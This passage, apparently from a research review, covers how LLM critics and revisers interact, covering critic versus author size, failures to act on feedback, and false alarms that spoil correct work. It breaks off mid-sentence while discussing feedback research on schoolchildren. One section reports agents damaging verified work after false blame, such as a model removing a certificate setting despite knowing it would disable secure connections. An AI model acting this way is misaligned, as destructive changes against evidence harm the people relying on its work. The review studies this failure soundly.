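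Ke and colleagues concluded that strong models are hard to improve because their answers are already good, while weak models have plenty of room to improve but follow instructions poorly. ChatGPT wrote all the answers in this comparison, so the claim about weak models was closer to a conjecture than a result. Later researchers tested it by varying the author model and the critic model separately.

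### Changing the critic and the author separately

Kim and colleagues ran two comparisons on 1,000 writing tasks from WritingBench. In the first, one author model revised the same draft twice, once with a small model's critique and once with a larger model's. In the second, a small author model and a larger one revised the same draft using the same critique. A judge model rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how fully the revision followed the critique. The benchmark's evaluator scored the text. The table shows how much higher each score was, on a ten-point scale, with the larger model.

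| Model that changed | Writer of the draft | Change in size | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain in text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic | Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic | Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic | Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
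| Author | Qwen3-4B | 4B to 32B | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Author | Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Author | Llama-3.2-3B | 3B to 70B | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Author | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics always wrote better-rated critiques, but the revised text was only slightly better. Larger authors followed the same critique much more closely and improved the text more. In the fairest comparison, on drafts by Qwen3-8B, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 0.09 points for the critic and 0.31 for the author.

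Some of that 0.31 may not come from the critique. A larger model would probably improve a small model's draft more even without advice, and this comparison has no condition that measures how much. The adherence scores are better evidence that larger models use advice well, because Kim and colleagues told the judge to ignore the general quality of the writing.

The same problem affects a claim by Yu and colleagues. They found that critique utility rises with the author model's size, and attributed this mainly to stronger models being better able to interpret critiques and follow instructions for revising. But critique utility compares the revision with the draft, so it would also rise if stronger authors were better at revising with or without advice.

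Yang, Harris and colleagues did include revision without a critique, and they also found that the reviser matters more than the critic. One model wrote a draft, a second criticised it and a third revised it, and the researchers varied the size of one model at a time. The reviser's size mattered more than the critic's in both model families and on all five kinds of task, which were scheduling, news summaries, logic puzzles, speeding up programs and filling in a missing sentence of a story. With Qwen3 models on the programming task, the best and worst critic sizes were 4 points apart, while the best and worst reviser sizes were 50 points apart. On scheduling, the differences were 9 and 32 points.

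Even with the smallest critic, at 0.6 billion parameters, scores averaged about 4 to 11 points higher than with no critique. In the samples the researchers read, the smallest critic's advice was usually sound when the largest critic's was, but less complete. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large critic's were free of misleading advice. Critic size made little difference partly because the critiques were similar, and partly because revisers did not always use the extra information in the large critic's critiques. The gains from the smallest critic also fit the result in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a strong author can benefit from a weaker model's critiques.

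Weak revisers often made drafts worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revision scored below the original draft, usually because a small model changed parts that were already right. But these small models were revising drafts by a model with 32 billion parameters. A weak author normally revises its own draft, which has fewer correct parts to damage.

### Advice that an author cannot carry out

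In two of the five critic comparisons by Kim and colleagues, the author followed the better-rated critiques less closely. In one of their examples, a story about martial arts and calligraphy, the smaller critic recommended adding a former rival, giving the mentor a larger role and showing the hero's effect on the village at the end. The author made most of these changes, and the revision scored 8.75 for adherence. The larger critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the villain's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue so that they fit together. Its critique was rated higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the author adopted only scattered pieces of it, and the revision scored only 3.50 for adherence.

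Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap, meaning that the changes requested in a critique are beyond the author's ability. They chose this example and three others because adherence had dropped, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. On average, revisions were still slightly better with the larger critic. An author that manages two of six ambitious changes will score poorly for adherence, but it may improve the text more than one that makes two small changes perfectly.

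Which of two critics helps more can also depend on how good the draft is. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares critics with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on answers with different starting scores. The largest critic helped most at every starting score. The middle one helped less than the smallest on poor answers but more on good answers, where it came close to the largest. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this reversal, because it would affect all three critics alike at any given starting score.

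### Training a critic for a particular author

If a critique's usefulness depends on who reads it, a developer can train the critic on how a particular author uses its advice. Kim and colleagues designed a reward for this, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore). A judge model reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the author followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the task. The critic's reward is the judge's overall score, from 1 to 10.

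Simpler rewards can be high even when a critique doesn't help the author. If the judge looks only at how much the text improved, a useless critique earns a high reward whenever the author improves the draft without its help. The same problem arises if the judge looks only at the critique, because impressive advice then earns a high reward even when the author can't use it.

Training alternates between the critic and the author. While the author stays fixed, the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the author revises the draft once with each. The critic learns through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each revision's score with the average of the four. If the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8, training makes the last critique more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect. Because the draft and the author are the same each time, differences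 in score mostly reflect the critiques, and partly randomness in revising and judging.

Then the researchers hold the critic fixed and train the author on pairs of drafts and revisions. They use only pairs in which a judge, who can't see the critiques, prefers the revision. In each round, they take 2,000 of these pairs and use a method called direct preference optimization to make the author's first drafts more like its revisions. They run the whole cycle three times so that the critic keeps up with the author.

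The author and the trained critics were all versions of Qwen3-8B. After training, the author wrote without a critic and got these WritingBench scores, out of 100.

| Critic used to train the author | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original author) | 72.33 |
| Untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for improvement in the text | 75.63 |
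| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore, alternating with the author | 76.72 |

The untrained critic produced 3.08 points of the 4.39-point improvement, so most of the gain did not require a trained critic. TAIScore and the alternating schedule added the other 1.31. TAIScore beat rewarding improvement alone by only 0.33 points. Scores varied by about 0.1 when the same trained author wrote new answers, but that doesn't show how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

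The advantage was clearer when the original author revised its drafts without further training. Critiques from the TAIScore critic added 1.81 points over revising without a critique, while those from the 120-billion-parameter model, which is 15 times as large, added only 0.52.

Kim and colleagues also trained critics for two weaker authors and used them to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 74.62 with the critic for Llama-3.2-3B, 75.08 with the one for Qwen3-4B, and 75.96 with its own. This suggests that a critic should match its author, but another explanation is that a critic may learn less about which advice is good when it is trained on a weak author's clumsy revisions.

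Human readers agreed with the main results. On 42 of 50 writing tasks, a majority of three readers preferred the author trained with the TAIScore critic to the original author, and on 3 they preferred the original. They preferred the alternating version to the single-stage version on 36 tasks and the single-stage version on 5.

### Repair rates when the feedback is complete

Feedback that misses nothing makes it easier to compare how well authors repair their work. *RefineBench* gives such feedback on 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each attempt, the author learns which requirements it failed and tries again, up to five attempts in total. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the net share of initial failures that had become passes by the fifth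 attempt.

| Author | Passes at first | Passes after feedback | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | 0.5% | 22.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 30.1% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 69.7% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 64.9% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 98.4% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 79.0% | 71% |

This supports Ke and colleagues' suspicion about weak models, which repaired less than a third of their failures even with complete feedback. Among stronger models, the quality of first attempts is only loosely related to how many failures they repair. GPT-5 made better first attempts than Claude Opus 4.1 but repaired far fewer of its failures, and the largest Llama model repaired slightly fewer than the 70-billion-parameter one.

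The models depended heavily on the feedback. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose only from 18.7% to 20.8%. When the researchers revealed half of the checklist, models met the requirements they were told about but made little progress on the rest.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, comparing five attempts with feedback after each failure against five independent attempts without it. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the benefit from feedback was almost uncorrelated with the benefit from extra independent attempts (−0.08), but with so few pairs, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

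Feedback narrowed the differences between models on one benchmark and widened them on another. On AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complicated instructions, the gap between the best and worst of seven models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last without feedback and tied for first with it. On HumanEval Pro, a programming test, the gap among four models grew from 10.8 points to 51.7.

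The kind of feedback probably explains much of this. On AdvancedIF, the feedback listed the instructions the answer had broken, and every model fixed at least 89% of its failed answers. On HumanEval Pro, the feedback showed the failed test with its expected and actual output, so the author had to work out the cause. The gap between weak and strong authors may therefore be small when the feedback states exactly what to change and large when they have to diagnose the problem themselves. The weakest model on AdvancedIF was still a frontier model, though, and the small models on RefineBench struggled even with explicit feedback.

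### When authors don't act on valid feedback

In one of the programming tasks, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name the instructions had mistakenly left out. The feedback showed the name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash, a weaker model, resubmitted the same code twice, then pointed out the mismatch on its fourth attempt but kept the old name. On the two programming benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

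Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 842 revisions against the feedback. It found that 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some of it and 22% with none. Revisions that dealt with all of it could still fail, because a change made to meet one requirement sometimes broke another that had been met.

Strong models also fail to make full use of feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini after every wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, but a filter kept the answer out of its feedback. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped improving before it reached the accuracy possible with full use of the feedback. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level.

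Jiang and colleagues then classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after the tenth attempt. In 63% to 100% of these errors, the model had failed to apply clear and accurate feedback, with the share depending on the benchmark and on whether the model used extended reasoning. Most of the other errors were due to faulty feedback. These percentages describe only the errors that remained, which were sometimes few. For example, Llama 4 Maverick eventually answered 96.5% of the questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science.

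The cause is unclear. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no more resistant to feedback, and neither familiar topics nor longer chains of reasoning made much difference. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option they had already been told was wrong, even though trying the others would have led to the answer. Forcing them to avoid their earlier answers helped but did not fully solve the problem.

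One possible cause is that models copy text they have been shown. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that operate software tools by writing commands. They never wrote the exact failed command before it appeared in the record, but they wrote it 19% of the time after seeing it with its error message. Most of the effect came from the command being in the record, not from the error message. This resembles the anchoring that Verma found in small code-writing models.

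Requiring an author to acknowledge advice may not help. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), one model solves mathematics problems and another reviews its work. When the researchers required the solver to acknowledge each piece of advice, the rate at which it neglected advice rose from 49% to 79%, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the rule by mentioning the advice without changing its answer. Placing the advice directly in the solver's working text gave better results.

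In these tests the critics usually had information that an ordinary critic lacks, such as the correct answer or the marking criteria. On tasks that require specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues found that authors fixed 73.8% of failed requirements when the critic could see the marking criteria. When it could not, they fixed 36.8%, about the same as the 36.5% fixed by independent attempts with no critique. So when a critique fails to help in practice, the reason may be that the critic lacked information, not that the author used the critique badly.

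### Do strong models correct fewer of their own mistakes?

One study appears to contradict the finding that stronger authors repair more. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school-level mathematics problems and asked them to check and correct their wrong answers without outside help. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 29.1%. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix.

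The evidence for a difference is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes and corrected 5 of them, so three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (6% to 35% for DeepSeek-Chat, 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 22% to 37% for Claude 3 Haiku). Even if DeepSeek-Chat's true correction rate equaled the other two models' combined rate, it would correct five or fewer of 30 mistakes about one time in eight.

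The evidence about deeper errors is weaker still, because the models classified their own mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat labelled 22% of its errors as arithmetic slips, and GPT-3.5 labelled 62%. But Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, so its classification of them is hard to trust. It also labelled far fewer of its errors as arithmetic slips (37%) than GPT-3.5 did, yet corrected slightly more of its mistakes, whereas the explanation predicts that a model with fewer slips would correct fewer.

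Li also found that, with up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its mistakes and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, but DeepSeek-Chat only 20.0%. The gap is too large to put down to chance, so the strong model's mistakes were harder for it to fix. But each model was retrying a different set of problems, so strong models are not necessarily worse at correcting themselves. DeepSeek-Chat failed only 6% of the problems, and these were probably among the hardest. A few may also have had faulty answer keys, which checking could not fix.

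None of this involved an outside critic, so it offers little evidence about how authors use advice. In the closest test, Li asked each model where its error was and gave that location back as a hint. Corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8. That rise would fit with strong authors making better use of advice, or at least giving themselves better hints, but three more corrections are too few to settle it.

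### Room to improve and the ability to use it

Suppose a critic finds every flaw and raises no false alarms. The author's gain is then its failure rate multiplied by its repair rate, or (1 − p) × f. A strong author has the lower failure rate but usually the higher repair rate, so it gains more only if its advantage in repairing is larger than the weak author's advantage in having more to repair:

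f(strong) / f(weak) > (1 − p(weak)) / (1 − p(strong))

On RefineBench, Llama-3.1-8B initially fails 98.6% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.1 fails 81.3%. The weaker model therefore has only 1.2 times as many failures to repair, but the stronger model repairs 3.4 times as large a share of its failures, so it gains 80 points while the weaker one gains 29.

On easier tasks the order could reverse. If the weak author passed 30% of them and the strong author 90%, the weak author would have seven times as many failures to repair. With the same repair rates as before, the weak author would gain 20 points and the strong author 10.

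The repair rates would probably also shift in the weak author's favour. Easier tasks should help the weak author carry out advice it could not use before. The strong author already repairs almost everything and would now fail only the hardest tasks. A real critic would also miss more of the strong author's mistakes, which would further reduce the strong author's gain.

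## When does criticism make good work worse?

An author who acts on a critic's false alarm may turn sound work into flawed work. If a person checks the alarm first, the work stays sound but the person has wasted time. Both harms grow as the author improves, even if the critic stays the same, because more of the work the critic reads is sound.

### The same critic is right less often about better work

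A critic rightly flags a share (1 − p)d of all pieces and wrongly flags a share pa, where p is the author's pass rate, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. So

share of alarms that are right = (1 − p)d / ((1 − p)d + pa)

The table applies this to 1,000 pieces of work, with illustrative rates and ten minutes to check each alarm.

| Pass rate p | Detection d | False alarm rate a | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms right | Minutes of checking per real flaw |
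|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 300 | 50 | 0.86 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 30 | 95 | 0.24 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 95 | 0.10 | 105 |

The critic is equally good in the first three rows, but someone reading its alarms would trust it in the first and probably ignore it in the third. The last row adds the drop in detection that Zhou and colleagues found with strong authors. As the net gain formula shows, damage to sound work also grows with the pass rate. If three in ten false alarms lead the author to spoil a sound piece, that ruins 15 pieces at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 28 at 0.95.

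In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) makes the same calculation with measured rates. Six current models reviewed short Python and Java programs. When they had to explain and fix any fault they found, they rejected 99.2% of the buggy programs and 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, 12% of rejections would be mistaken if 30 in 100 programs were buggy, 35% if 10 were, and about 75% if only 2 were, even though the models would miss fewer than 1% of the buggy programs.

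A similar false alarm rate does little harm when the first attempts are poor. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten agents that check their own solutions to command-line tasks. About 10% of correct solutions did not get a clean result, yet 93% of the errors the agents reported were real. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the last, so at least a quarter of the first solutions must have been wrong.

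### Right answers lost in self-correction

Studies of self-correction gave early warnings that criticism can make good work worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some of the gains in earlier work had depended on using an answer key to identify which answers needed correcting.

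Lin and colleagues show how much it helps to know exactly which answers are wrong before revising. They gave 15 older models a fixed set of answers, 48.4% of which were right. Average accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the models revised every answer but rose by 6.7 points when they revised only the wrong ones, a difference of 8.6 points.

*RealCritic* (January 2025) tested six models on criticising and correcting their own answers to maths and science questions. Most changed fewer than 5% of all answers from wrong to right, and often changed more than 10% from right to wrong. Five of the six lost accuracy on average. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which gained 3.3 points overall but lost 23 and 28 points on two specialised science tests.

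The losses could be larger when the models corrected other models' solutions. On the same two science tests, they turned 15 to 30% of all solutions from right to wrong. Half of the solutions were right to begin with, so the models made roughly 30 to 60% of the correct ones wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger to polished work. Where they could, the researchers chose correct solutions from weaker models, because such solutions often reach the right answer through unclear or faulty steps. A critic may have had good reason to object to those steps.

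False criticism was also the main cause of damage in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of college-level materials science. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that did not exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The larger drop on easy questions is consistent with the models having more right answers to lose there.

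More recent results are more favorable to self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks and found that self-correction improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on logic problems that ask for true or false values that satisfy a formula. A model can check a solution to such a problem clause by clause, and none of the five changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Gemini Pro, the strongest model, improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, changing 1.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 0.4% from right to wrong.

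Accuracy can rise even when a model abandons many of its right answers. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% although it abandoned about three quarters of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose because it had so many wrong answers to change, and some of the right ones may have been lucky guesses. A model that started at 90% and abandoned right answers at the same rate would become far less accurate. Even Gemini Pro lost 27% of its right answers on these questions, compared with about 0.5% on the reasoning tasks. So the risk depends both on how strong the model is and on whether it can check the answer.

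### What agents do when a critic wrongly blames them

An agent that gets a false alarm about its work from someone else can still decide to leave the work alone. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents do so in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Each of their 365 tasks began with correct work. The agent then received a message or found a file that blamed this work for a later problem but did not name a fix. Records in the workspace supported the existing work, but the agent could not get the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

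Across 14 recent models, agents damaged the work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax M2.7) of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The weaker models mostly accepted the criticism and acted on it. The stronger models did less damage, but when they did damage the work, they had often already found evidence supporting it.

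These rates are probably higher than an ordinary critique would produce, because Mao and colleagues made the accusations impossible to check, and many came with pressure from a superior or a claim of urgency. When a critic objects to a particular line of code, the author can test the objection.

Even correct criticism can make work worse, because the author may break one part while repairing another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents told only that "verification failed" repaired a third to a half of their failures in one round, but the rate at which they broke things that had worked also rose by 3 to 9 points. The net gain formula leaves out this damage because it treats each piece of work as either right or wrong.

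### Some false alarms turn out to be right

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. On average across the models and three benchmarks, the models rejected 41.9% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 60.7% when they also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix. Jin and Chen call this over-correction.

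Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models. Under the original scoring, the models rejected 14.9% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and fix. Farrag then checked the programs and found that 79 of those an audit had passed as correct failed on valid inputs, for example because a number grew too large for the program to store. With the labels corrected, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Much of the apparent over-correction was therefore accurate criticism of flawed programs. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

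The rate at which critics rejected correct programs also depended on the model. When required to supply an explanation and a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. These figures use the audited labels before the final corrections.

Farrag also ran the proposed fixes. Among programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program or would not run. This is close to the 0.3 chance of spoiling in the illustrative cases, though the sample is only 121 fixes. When the program was buggy, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests.

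With these rates, the critic would do more good than harm until the author's pass rate reached about 98%. But nearly all the bugs were ones people had planted in short functions, and the models caught almost all of them. If the detection rate were 0.2 and the repair rate 0.5, as might happen with a strong author's own mistakes, the break-even pass rate would fall to about 85%.

### CriticGPT and the trade between missed and invented bugs

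In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to help people review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, trying to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly.

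The researchers tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural ones that a human rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot, but they differed from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The natural bugs were easier to find, since someone had already found them.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented more problems and raised more trivial complaints than people did.

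A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues searched through 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, scoring each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

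Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique could delete, edit or add comments. They wrote more thorough reviews than contractors without help. They also caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, while reporting fewer imaginary ones.

Both sets of test programs contained known bugs, so none of these comparisons shows how CriticGPT treats sound work. The researchers came closer to testing this when they ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

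The critic found serious faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of its alarms did not lead to a serious fault. Some of those alarms may have been valid minor points, and some of the 24% that did lead to one may be cases where a mistaken critique persuaded the reader.

### What changed when OpenAI deployed a code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an automated reviewer to check every code change its staff proposed, along with more than 100,000 outside changes a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team chose to accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They reasoned that developers would stop using a reviewer that raised too many false alarms, and it would then catch no bugs.

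They express the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. If S is the saving, V the cost of checking and F the damage, the comment is worth showing when the chance that it is right exceeds

(V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to losing another five minutes. The critic then helps only if the share of its alarms that are real exceeds 15/65, or about 0.23. In the table at the start of this section, alarms about the weakest author easily exceed this threshold, while alarms about the author with a pass rate of 0.95 barely do. If the critic's detection rate for the stronger author also falls to 0.2, it should not comment on that author's work.

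Trębacz and colleagues say that automated checks on a model in training, unlike the deployed reviewer, can be over-sensitive, because they are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while the reviewer has to work out what the developer intended.

The reviewer's comments led to changes slightly less often on model-written code. It commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for human-written changes. A higher rate of false alarms on Codex's work could explain the gap, but people may also care less about small faults in work they delegated to an agent, and authors sometimes ignore good comments or act on bad ones. Trębacz and colleagues take the numbers as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective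 on both kinds of code.

Another of their tests fits better with the idea that model-written code is harder to review. They gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many known bugs it found. It consistently found more in human-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as they reduced the computation. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The test covers only bugs people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that everyone missed.

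### Letting the critic find nothing wrong

The simplest remedy is to make it easy for the critic to approve the work, since asking what is wrong with an answer implies that something is. But permission to approve may not be enough. Jin and Chen's prompts all allowed the models to accept a program, yet the models rejected correct programs more often when they had to supply a fix with each rejection.

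Asking a critic only for a verdict reduces false alarms but gives up the explanation and the fix. Farrag estimates that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, asking for explanations and fixes as well adds about 2 false alarms and yields 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. A system that only filters answers has no use for those fixes, but a developer who needs to repair the code might accept the extra false alarms to get them. Asking for a verdict first, and for a diagnosis only after a rejection, might reduce false alarms and still produce fixes, but it takes a second call to the model, and Farrag did not test it.

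### A higher bar for strong authors

A critic can also require more evidence before it flags a strong author's work. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that the work is flawed multiplied by d/a, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. At a pass rate of 0.95, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 19, so most alarms are correct only if the detection rate is more than 19 times the false alarm rate. In most rows of the table, it is only 6 times as high.

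Suppose a stricter setting lowers the critic's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.4 and its false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.02. Over 1,000 pieces by the strong author, the critic misses 10 more real flaws but raises 76 fewer false alarms. For an author with a pass rate of 0.5, it misses 100 more real flaws and raises only 40 fewer false alarms. The stricter setting therefore makes sense for the strong author but not for the weaker one, unless a false alarm does much more harm than a missed flaw.

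A developer can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems or as many findings as possible. To choose the threshold for reporting problems well, the developer needs to know the author's pass rate on the kind of work under review. A stricter threshold causes the reviewer to miss more flaws in strong work, where critics already miss many.

Another way to filter out false alarms is to ask the critic twice and keep only the objections it repeats, but this may not help much. When Farrag's reviewers judged a correct program again after rejecting it, they accepted it in only 28 of 167 cases. Better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better on both counts when it could see the whole codebase and run code, catching more critical problems, though such a review takes longer than reading the change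 alone.

### Keeping a revision only if it is better

Another safeguard is to let the critic prompt a revision but keep the original unless the revision is better. This works best when something other than the critic can compare the two. Jin and Chen designed a filter that runs the original program and the critic's fix on the same tests and on extra generated inputs. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter overturns the critic's rejection of the original.

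In the original study, the filter cut false rejections on one benchmark from 54.8% to 16.3%. Farrag's replication started from a much lower rate, and false rejections of Python programs fell from 12.5% to 8.6%. The filter also let through a few more buggy programs, raising the share accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. The benefit was smaller partly because many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 of them, the supposedly correct program and the proposed fix gave different outputs, and the written requirement supported the fix in 57 cases and the program in 2.

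Essays and research reports have no tests to run, so a judge model has to choose between the original and the revision, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it picks the better version with probability q. The system then keeps a share q of the repairs and a share 1 − q of the spoiled pieces. For the strong author in the first illustrative table, revision repaired 0.9% of all pieces and spoiled 2.7%, so the judge would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the system to gain. With q at 0.8, the net loss of 1.8 points from keeping every revision becomes a gain of about 0.2. To get that very small gain, the author has to write every revision and the judge has to read both versions.

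An agent working on a live system may not get the chance to compare versions, because its first change can do lasting damage. Mao and colleagues therefore tried controls that act before the change. One required the agent to find new, checkable evidence before reversing or deleting verified work. For two of the models, this cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. A stricter control, which blocked irreversible actions when the agent already seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence, reduced the share to 10.8%. Because every accusation in the benchmark was false, the experiment could not measure how many justified corrections these controls would also prevent.

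## What does research on human learners say about feedback at different levels?

On average, feedback helps people learn. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 994 results from 435 studies in education and found an average effect of d = 0.48, meaning that the average scores with and without feedback differed by 0.48 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, the average student with feedback would score higher than about 68% of students without it.

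The results vary widely around that average. Before Wisniewski and colleagues removed 35 extreme results to calculate it, 17% of all results were negative. Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996) pooled 607 results, not all from education. The average of these results was 0.41, but more than a third were negative. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that chance could not explain so many negative results, though some small studies would show harm by chance even if feedback always helped. They noted in a later summary that whether the feedback reported success or failure made no difference on average. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it draws attention away from the task and towards the self.

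The content of the feedback mattered too. In the analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, and feedback that marked answers right or wrong or gave the correct answer had an effect of 0.46. Feedback that also explained how to do the task and how to monitor one's own work had an effect of 0.99. The last figure comes from only 42 results, and effects overall were larger in studies without a control group (0.63) than in studies with one (0.42). Still, it suggests that a full critique helps more than only marking answers right or wrong. The learner's starting level was not among the six study features the analysis compared, so these averages don't show whether weak or strong students gain more.

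### An experiment with schoolchildren

People who know more about a subject may also be more motivated or better at reasoning, which makes it hard to tell why feedback affects them differently. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, got around this by creating the difference in knowledge themselves. They recruited 108 children aged seven to nine who could not solve any of four problems like this one:

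3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __

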